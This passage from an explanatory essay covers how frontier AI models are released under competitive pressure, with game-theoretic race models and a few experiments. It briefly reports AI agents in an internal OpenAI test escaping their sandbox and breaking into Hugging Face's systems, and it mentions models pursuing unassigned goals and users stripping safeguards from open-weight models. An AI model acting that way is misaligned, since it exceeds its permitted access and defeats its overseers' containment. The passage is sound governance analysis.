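# Releasing powerful AI under competitive pressure, and responding when it goes wrong

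## What it means to release an AI model, and what can be undone

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model handles many kinds of task, including writing text and computer code, answering questions about science and, often, working with images and sound. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it. The developer mostly decides when to release a model, how widely, and with what precautions, usually while competitors are close behind. Many of the risks become apparent only after the model has reached large numbers of people, a few of them malicious, so the company has to decide before it has most of the evidence.

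Governments have the same problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for firm data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A company also loses money while it waits.

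### From training to release

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. The finished model is a very large file of these numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run it.

Training a model is harder to undo than giving people access to it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, makes this comparison in a footnote to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). If a company ends public access or its own staff's use, the risks from that use end too. But stopping a training run doesn't remove the weights that already exist, and a thief can still copy them.

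The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems start using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets a different aim for each stage. During research, the company tries to contain the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. During internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After external deployment, it guards against misuse and misbehavior at scale. The company can halt internal use at any time, but outsiders may be harmed before it does. METR says this could happen if employees secretly misuse the model or if the model pursues goals that nobody gave it. Something close to the second case happened in July 2026, when AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for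 sharing AI models (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026, *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*).

In a limited release, the developer gives access to selected customers or partners. It knows who they are and can cut them off one by one. A general release opens the model to anyone who signs up, through a product such as a chatbot or through an API, a programming interface that lets other software send requests to the model. Either way, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users see only the answers. OpenAI (2024) said it offers its models as services partly because control over access lets it enforce its policies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a 2026 paper on open models, lists steps such a developer can still take after release, including updating the safety filters, revoking access, monitoring use and shutting the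 whole system down. Such steps are called deployment corrections.

However, these measures can't undo harm that has already happened. Shutting down a model stops the next fraudulent email but does not return the money lost to the last one. If a user has already copied working attack code, it will still work after the shutdown. We therefore need to distinguish between reversing a release and reversing its effects, because a release can be easy to withdraw even when some of its effects are permanent.

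An open-weight release publishes the model file itself, and the developer cannot withdraw it afterward. Users can copy the model, alter it, run it on their own machines and pass it on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer can ship monitoring tools with the weights, but users can trivially switch them off. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer can no longer watch for patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. The same paper notes that running and modifying the very largest models takes money and expertise, which keeps most amateurs out. However, once one capable person has tampered with a model, that version can spread to everybody else.

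Open weights are useful because outside researchers can study the model and anyone can adapt it without asking permission. The debate is mostly about whether to release the most capable models this way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Seger and colleagues, who recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable systems and proposed staged or gated access instead, to keep many of the benefits.

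A model's weights can also become public earlier than its developer planned, or against its wishes. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes an early leak of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In 2022 its developer, Stability AI, offered a hosted version first and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Reversible forms of release stay reversible only if nobody steals or leaks the weights.

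### Weighing benefit against harm

A company deciding whether to release a model has to weigh the benefits to users, the income, and what it can learn from watching people use the model against the harm to users and to people who never used it. Among the benefits, Bengio and colleagues point to useful applications in healthcare, scientific research and education, though uptake is very uneven around the world.

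*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, starts from the standard economics of product safety. If customers can tell which products are dangerous, they avoid them or pay less for them. An unsafe product also damages its maker's reputation and invites lawsuits and regulation. A company that looks far enough ahead should therefore want to sell safe products, even if it cares only about profit.

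This reasoning assumes that customers are well informed, and AI customers mostly aren't. People can't evaluate an airliner's software by flying in it, and a large neural network is, if anything, harder to inspect. The reasoning also assumes that the harm falls on the customer. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians as well as the drivers who chose the cars. Economists call harm to people outside the transaction an external cost, and AI causes a lot of it. For example, the victim of an AI-written scam may never have been a customer of the company whose model wrote it. Unless the law makes the company pay, very little of that loss appears in its accounts, so a company could estimate its own costs honestly and still release earlier than the public would want.

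(Askell and colleagues do not believe that AI companies care only about profit. They assume it in order to study a bad case, and they warn that treating companies this way may help to make it true.)

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. While a better diagnostic tool is in testing, the patients it would have helped go without it. Cybersecurity provides a recent example. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives people who protect computer systems an edge over people who attack them. Both sides can use the same models to find security holes, so if defenders have to wait until attackers have comparable tools, they lose the chance to fix the holes first. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. It seems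 to favor limited release to defenders over release to everyone, since a model open to all would reach attackers on the same day.

How much a delay improves safety also depends on what other models are available. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-120b model on practical laboratory know-how relevant to biological weapons before publishing the model's weights in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Withholding a model protects people less when similar ones are already available. This is part of the problem, because every company can point to its competitors' models to justify releasing its own.

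### Where the pressure comes from

Competitive pressure is the expected loss of customers, money, staff or strategic position from releasing later than a rival. It comes most plainly from customers, because the first company into a market can win users who then find it a nuisance to switch. That company can also secure scarce resources early, such as the hardware, data and research talent that Askell and colleagues mention. Careful testing takes time that a company could use to gain these advantages.

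They are less sure that being first is an advantage than people who cite the "AI race" tend to be. Companies that arrive late can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and see what customers and regulators want, and some business research finds that latecomers often do better. If being first is worth little in AI, companies have only weak pressure to cut corners. Their analysis covers the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage and companies hurry just to stay ahead in a race that may have no end.

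Investors add to the pressure. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Investors presumably value it that highly because they expect years of growth, and a long gap between products would put the valuation in doubt.

The need to attract and keep staff can push a company to move faster or slower. Researchers are scarce, which gives a company a reason to look like the leader, but some leave when they think it is moving too fast. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, left in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

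National rivalry is another source of pressure. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, lists among the dangers of AI that authoritarian states might pull ahead of democratic ones. Anyone who shares this concern has a reason to treat moving slowly as a risk in itself.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that competition may soon lead the company in front to release its models later, not earlier. A public release takes a lot of dull work on filters, user interfaces, legal matters and agreements with cloud providers. It may also provoke the government. If the big prize is to be first to superintelligence, a leading company could do better by keeping its best model internal and using it to build the next one. Competition would still push the company to use its models hastily, but out of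 public view.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Release became a safety question in February 2019, when OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with about a page of coherent prose, although this often took several tries and it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described the decision as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret on safety grounds.

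In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It also conceded that other researchers could build the same thing, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to talk.

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of the model and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full size and the next was about a quarter. A third followed in August and the full model in November. Each version was released with open weights, so if something went wrong, OpenAI could withhold the larger versions but could not take back the ones already published.

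The findings that OpenAI published with the full model were mixed:

- Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size and 6.07 for the one below that.
- A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could turn the model into a generator of extremist propaganda, for four different ideologies.
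- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to work alone.
- The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Opinion had split at once, roughly by profession. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that many machine-learning researchers saw the decision as a bid for media attention and as harmful to open science, because outsiders could not check the results. People in AI policy mostly approved. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the Keras programming library, was among those who called it a publicity stunt. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, ran essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* predicted that people would learn to distrust generated text as they had learned to distrust photographs after Photoshop. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their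 Full Language Model* replied that fakes had never been easier to make and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

The absence of misuse is equally consistent with a harmless model and a successful precaution, because OpenAI gathered that evidence while it was still mostly withholding the strongest version. The Cornell scores are more useful because they gave the company a specific reason to think that the final stage would add little danger. OpenAI had those scores because it released the model in stages.

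### Releasing early and often

OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3, the next model in the series. In June 2020 it began giving developers access through an API, and it made "continuous iteration" the core of its approach, later known as iterative deployment. The company releases each improvement fairly soon, watches how people use it, and uses the lessons to make the next model safer. OpenAI argues that theory and laboratory work cannot predict every problem, and that a series of modest changes gives society time to adjust and brings people the benefits sooner.

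All this assumes that progress is gradual. OpenAI says as much, and in the same 2025 post it recast the GPT-2 release as a product of its earlier belief that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all mental work, would arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, had worked on the release and objected strongly. Nolan reports that he said the release was not based on that belief, and that releasing a model in steps and sharing the lessons was already iterative deployment. He was more worried that the new account would lead to a rule under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them".

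Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the method works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, and that OpenAI's models might differ too much from each other. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that dangerous abilities could reach the public before anyone had dealt with them. Both points matter most when the harm is permanent. A company can learn from a wave of spam and block the next one, but it can't learn this way from a model that helps someone start an epidemic. If the model's weights are public, the company can't even stop a second person from trying.

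OpenAI accepts part of this. It expects that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits, and suggests releasing those models only to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself.

Patel would instead bar companies from using a model to help build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. Companies could take time to add safeguards before release, but a company that judged a model unfit for release would have to stop using it for this work too. He thinks a model whose safeguards are too unreliable for customers is also too dangerous to help build the next generation of AI, because its mistakes or sabotage could carry over into a more powerful system.

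## Models of why rival companies release too early

Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models to work out when competition makes companies release AI too early. "Too early" can mean earlier than is best for everyone the release affects, or earlier than the companies themselves would choose if they could decide together. People in the industry do worry about the second possibility. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

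A model of this kind is an argument with explicit assumptions. It can show that certain incentives lead to a race and which of them matter most, but not whether real companies face those incentives. Nearly all the numbers below are illustrative.

### A race with one prize

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so any increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

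A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ sets how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. If µ is large, teams differ so much in ability that skimping rarely changes who wins. If µ is close to 0, the race depends almost entirely on skimping, and every team drops all its precautions.

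Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning gives it s and losing gives it s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams. The benefit and the added risk balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls when there are more teams or when they dislike each other more.

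The formulas for the other cases are messier, but it is easy to put numbers into them. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, the probability of disaster comes out as follows:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams increases the risk of disaster. More surprisingly, so does letting teams know each other's capabilities. If all capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the second team is and gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. A team that knows nothing about its position doesn't have this reason to take risks.

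Both findings have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. If teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

The model fits a race to a single finish line better than it fits ordinary product releases, because companies release AI systems repeatedly, can watch what rivals do, and can change course. Losing customers to a competitor is also far less bad than a disaster, so an enmity of 1 is extreme.

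### When safety becomes a collective action problem

Askell and colleagues make the argument in terms closer to ordinary business. If one company spends less on safety to go faster, its rivals expect to finish lower in the race, so each has a reason to spend less too. In the worst case, the companies keep cutting until winning is barely worth it.

Competition doesn't make companies release too early in every industry, even though drug companies, for example, also earn more by reaching the market sooner. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Competition can still push companies in older industries towards the minimum level of safety, but these forces have raised that minimum to a level that most people accept.

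They call the race a collective action problem, meaning that all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Cooperating here means continuing to spend enough on safety, and the companies can still compete over everything else. Some collective action problems are good for the public. A price war, for example, hurts the firms in it but helps their customers. In a race on safety, however, outsiders bear part of the harm.

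A little algebra makes clear what would help. Say a company gets *a* if both it and its rival are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

There are five ways to encourage care: more trust (a higher *p*), a better result from joint care, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that is careless alone, and a worse result when everyone is careless. But trust helps only if being careful is the better choice against a careful rival. If *c* is larger than *a* and *d* is larger than *b*, no amount of trust is enough to make care the better choice.

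Companies' beliefs about the payoffs matter as much as the payoffs themselves. *Against racing to AGI*, a draft by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that people who favor racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner gets, and neglect the alternatives. If that is right, some of the race comes from a mistake, and correcting it would slow the race without any agreement between rivals.

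### A worked example

Two firms have similar models ready, and each can run its final tests or skip them. If only one firm skips them, it gets to market first and earns 100, while the other earns nothing. If they arrive together, they earn 50 each. The chance of an accident is 10% for a firm that skips the tests and 1% for a firm that runs them. An accident costs the firm 30 and outsiders 300. Both firms eventually release, so the second one can also have an accident.

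If the rival tests, a firm that skips testing expects 100 minus 10% of 30, or 97, while a firm that tests expects 50 minus 1% of 30, or 49.7. If the rival skips, skipping gives 50 − 3 = 47 and testing gives 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Each firm does better by skipping whatever the rival does, so both skip and expect 47, although both would expect 49.7 if they both tested. Each firm loses only 2.7 this way, but outsiders' expected loss rises from 6 to 60.

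There are two natural remedies. The law could make the firm pay for all the harm it causes, so that an accident costs it 330 instead of 30. Or the market could be less lopsided, so that the first firm earns 60 and the second 40.

| Version of the game | Rival tests: skip / test | Rival skips: skip / test | Gain from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, no liability | 97 / 49.7 | 47 / −0.3 | 47.3 |
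| Winner takes all, full liability | 67 / 46.7 | 17 / −3.3 | 20.3 |
| 60/40 split, no liability | 57 / 49.7 | 47 / 39.7 | 7.3 |
| 60/40 split, full liability | 27 / 46.7 | 17 / 36.7 | −19.7 |

Neither remedy works alone, but together they make testing more profitable than skipping it. Full liability fails alone because a firm that skips testing also takes 50 from its rival. Society gains nothing from this transfer, and liability to outsiders doesn't reduce the firm's gain. Economists' usual expectation that a firm will behave well if it pays for all the harm it does therefore doesn't hold here. In this game, skipping adds 9 percentage points to the chance of an accident. With full liability, that costs the firm 29.7 on average, so testing is more profitable only if the first firm's share of the market is below about 80%. Without liability, the extra cost is just 2.7, and the share has to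 be below about 53%.

Full liability is also hard to achieve. As Askell and colleagues point out, a company can't pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to accidents that would bankrupt it many times over.

The last column of the table is the same whether the rival tests or skips, so a firm gains nothing from knowing what its rival will do. This changes if the game is repeated, because each firm can then threaten to stop testing if the other does. With winner takes all and no liability, a firm that skips while its rival tests gains 47.3 at once, then loses only 2.7 a round after both start skipping, so the gain takes 18 rounds to wipe out. With full liability, it gains 20.3 and then loses 29.7 a round, so one round is enough. Liability that is too weak to make a firm test in a one-off game can therefore still make it much easier for firms to hold each other to testing in a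 repeated one.

### Slowing down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study this kind of mutual restraint in a race that goes on indefinitely. They wrote after Amodei had publicly called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026 and the heads of several rival companies had backed him. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level of safety knowledge. Once it is above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk per unit of time stays the same or rises as the gap widens.

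Profits grow at rate α with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Two cutoffs follow, and they have a fairly simple meaning. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm races, it gains (1 − g)α compared with what it would have if it held back while its rival did the same as before. What matters is how these compare with the "effective hazard", a single rate that sums up how dangerous racing is:

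- Below the first cutoff, firms race, and no equilibrium of the basic game keeps two level firms at the pace of safety for good.
- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- Above the second cutoff, pacing remains an equilibrium, and racing at all times does not. A leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

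In one of their examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. If a firm with a slight lead slows down and its rival never will, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That difference of only about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing toward a disaster they would both rather avoid.

When the hazard is low, the firms don't have a coordination problem, because they prefer to race together. But Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit. A risk that is low on that measure could still be far too high for everyone else, and no amount of trust between the companies would help.

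Fudenberg and Koh then ask what happens if firms can't see each other's unreleased models. A rival sees a firm's new capability only after a fixed delay, when the firm deploys it. A firm can therefore race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival notices and responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR. They assume that a hidden model does no harm until deployment, which understates the risk of internal deployment, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were in an internal test.

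So information makes racing safer in this model but more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, because teams can respond to it differently. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses only once, so a leader that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety. When firms can respond to each other over time, each can slow down knowing it would see a rival speed up. The AI industry looks more like this second situation, at least as long as no company expects a single model to decide the race.

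Even then, learning of a rival's actions sooner is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can stop only once, permanently, and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If it travels fast, each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. They also let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When firms have little trust that their rival is not this type, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a moderate amount of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and faster news can at first make things worse because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

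### More rivals, and the size of each force

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom once someone succeeds. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

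They find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. Mergers are a difficult option because competition authorities may block them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each force contributes. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, so delay usually reduces the danger. Gan uses "hurdle" to mean the amount of danger another month's delay would have to remove before a lab would accept the delay.

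For a racing lab the hurdle is 8.3% a month. (The unit is cumulative hazard. Lowering it by 1% raises the chance of getting through without a catastrophe by about 1% of what it was.) The hurdle has three parts:

- **Discounting, 0.25%.** Money that arrives later is worth less.
- **Shared hazard, 0.50%.** Each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds.
- **The contest, 7.5%.** Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize.

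If one rule set the same pace for all three labs to maximize their joint profit, only the first part would remain. The takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

These figures are less precise than they look. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to match. The 7.5% is the part that discounting and shared hazard don't explain, so it would include the effect of any other reason labs have for hurrying.

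Gan reports that, even within the model, the contest's importance depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39%, because the two forces multiply each other. The average of the two orders is 65%. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%, and the shared hazard accounts for the larger part of the gap. The safest reading is that wanting to beat rivals could plausibly account for much of the hurry to release, but nobody knows how much.

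Gan's policy results depend less on the exact split. If one lab slows to the pace set by the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the risk only to about 54%, because the labs respond by racing harder. The risk rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five.

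One result is that if every lab published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case and notes that real disclosures are late and incomplete, and reach foreign rivals. Publishing findings also differs from releasing a model's weights, which may disclose little about how the company made the model.

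### Delays, standards and taxes

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) deals most directly with the date of release. In its model, two firms improve their AI systems over time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and each picks a release date. A better system is worth more to customers and does less harm to society. The first firm to release gets a larger share of the market. Both firms would like to wait, but each fears that the other will go first, so they release long before the best date for society. In Qi's numerical example, the first firm gets 70% of the market, and the firms release at time 0.38, when their systems have reached about 32% of maximum quality. The best date for society is 2.64, when the systems would have reached about 93%.

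Qi compares several remedies. A minimum quality standard works perfectly if the regulator sets it at the right level, because neither firm can then gain by rushing. A tax equal to the social harm moves release only to 0.78. This matches the worked game above, where firms that had to pay for all the damage still had a reason to release first.

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes models less safe. If firms had to announce that a model was ready, freeze it, and then wait before releasing it, Qi argues that they would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait. They would release on the same date as before, but with less finished models. A wait of 0.19 would cut quality from 32% to about 17%.

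This doesn't seem to follow from Qi's own assumptions. Under the waiting rule, a firm's payoff is the same as before, with the announcement date in place of the release date, except that the money arrives later. That discount is the same whatever date a firm picks, so it gives neither firm a reason to pick a different one. Both should announce exactly when they would otherwise have released. Quality would stay at 32%, and the models would simply come out later. (Qi labels the paper "preliminary and incomplete", and it also misdescribes the model of Armstrong and colleagues as a game with two players and two choices.)

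By Qi's own account, the result depends on the freeze. If firms can keep improving the model while they wait, Qi expects quality to rise, though they could cancel out that gain by announcing sooner. A weaker claim still holds: a wait won't improve the model if nobody may fix anything during it, whereas a standard can. Such a wait could still be useful if outsiders spent it testing the model or preparing for its release.

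The case for standards also rests on a questionable assumption. Qi supposes that a better model is always safer, and that a perfect model does no harm. This is reasonable for faults such as false answers but wrong for misuse, because a more capable model may be more help to someone planning a cyberattack. A standard for frontier models would have to measure danger and safeguards separately from quality, which a regulator may find much harder.

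### One mistaken company is enough

Companies could release too early even if they had no interest in profit. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for the world and can each take some step alone. Each person estimates the step's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step will therefore be taken if even one person mistakenly estimates its value as positive.

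A harmful model can be released even if no company is greedy, biased or especially bad at judging. Suppose that five companies hold similar models, and that releasing one would do harm equal to one standard error (the typical size of the mistake) of a company's estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each company has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release to be good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one releases is 58%. With ten companies it would be 82%.

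Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who in 1859 released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many others could have released rabbits but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 58% figure holds only if the companies' errors are independent. Real companies read the same research and run similar tests, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure toward 16%. Agreement among several companies is also less reassuring, because they may all have missed the same thing.

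The unilateralist's curse is worst for steps that nobody can take back, such as open-weight releases. A company can withdraw a hosted release, but even one can set off others, because rivals can point to it to justify their own.

One response is for each company to demand a stronger case for release when more companies could make the same decision. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger it should be for people who initially think an action is as likely to be good as bad. If two such people could each take the action, each should do so only if its estimated benefit is above about half a standard error. With four people, the threshold rises to a full standard error. A company under competitive pressure is likely to accept a weaker case instead, since having more rivals raises the chance that another company will release first.

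### Whether competition can reward safety

Most of these models ignore the customers that firms lose after accidents. A firm that skips its tests may therefore lose business to its rival, so competition should push firms toward safety.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which unsafe teams move faster, but they alone risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Teams tend to copy whatever has worked for others. If the prize is large and close, and unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, safe behavior spreads only when the risk of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the teams would all do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behavior still takes over. Below 33%, teams do better on average by taking the risk, though this ignores effects on anyone outside the race. If the finish is far away and teams earn mainly from steady income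 along the way, safe behavior does much better, and it prevails at a 60% risk.

The same objection can be raised against the worked game. Suppose that, in the 60/40 split without liability, an accident sends all of a firm's customers to its rival, and that both firms lose all their customers if both have accidents. Skipping still has a slightly higher expected payoff than testing, at 51.4 against 49.7 if the rival tests and 46.5 against 45.2 if it skips. If the risk of an accident after skipping rises from 10% to 15%, testing has the higher payoff even without liability, by 49.7 to 46.8 if the rival tests and 48.2 to 44.4 if it skips. In a winner-takes-all market, however, the threat of losing every customer is far too weak to make testing the better choice. At the original 10% risk, a firm that skips while its rival tests still expects 87.

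So the objection is right about some accidents. Competition can reward safety when failures are fairly common, when customers notice them and know whose fault they are, and when a decent alternative is available. All of these conditions hold when a coding assistant deletes its users' files, but almost none hold when a model helps a stranger write a convincing scam, because the victim may never learn which model wrote it.

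Customers learn which products to trust from their record of failures, so rare catastrophes are the hardest risk for them to judge. When an accident happens only once in many releases, a reckless company can look as safe as a careful one for years while releasing its products sooner. After an accident, customers may blame AI in general and take their business away from the careful company too.

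## Experiments on risk-taking in races and after near misses

The mathematical models of AI races assume that companies work out their payoffs and act on them. Experimenters can check whether people behave that way in a laboratory, where they control the prize, the risk and what each player knows. But the players are usually students or online volunteers competing for small sums. Researchers have also tested whether people who take a risk and get away with it by luck feel safer the next time, which could make them careless even without rivals.

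### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each player got 2 units if both chose Unsafe and 1 if both chose Safe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2.

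The winner, but not the loser, could still lose all the money from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With the 60% cap, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing the money.

Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's two preregistered hypotheses held. They expected people to play Safe more often when the cap was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups chose Unsafe 56.4% and 55.8% of the time. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

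The first result is surprising because the two caps give players very different reasons to be careful. The table shows a player's expected earnings, in units, from making the same choice in every round against a rival who does the same. It uses the study's payoff formulas and the average race length of nine rounds.

| Cap on the winner's risk | Rival always Safe: play Safe / Unsafe | Rival always Unsafe: play Safe / Unsafe |
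|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 / 109.4 | 5.4 / 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 / 48.6 | 5.4 / 27.2 |
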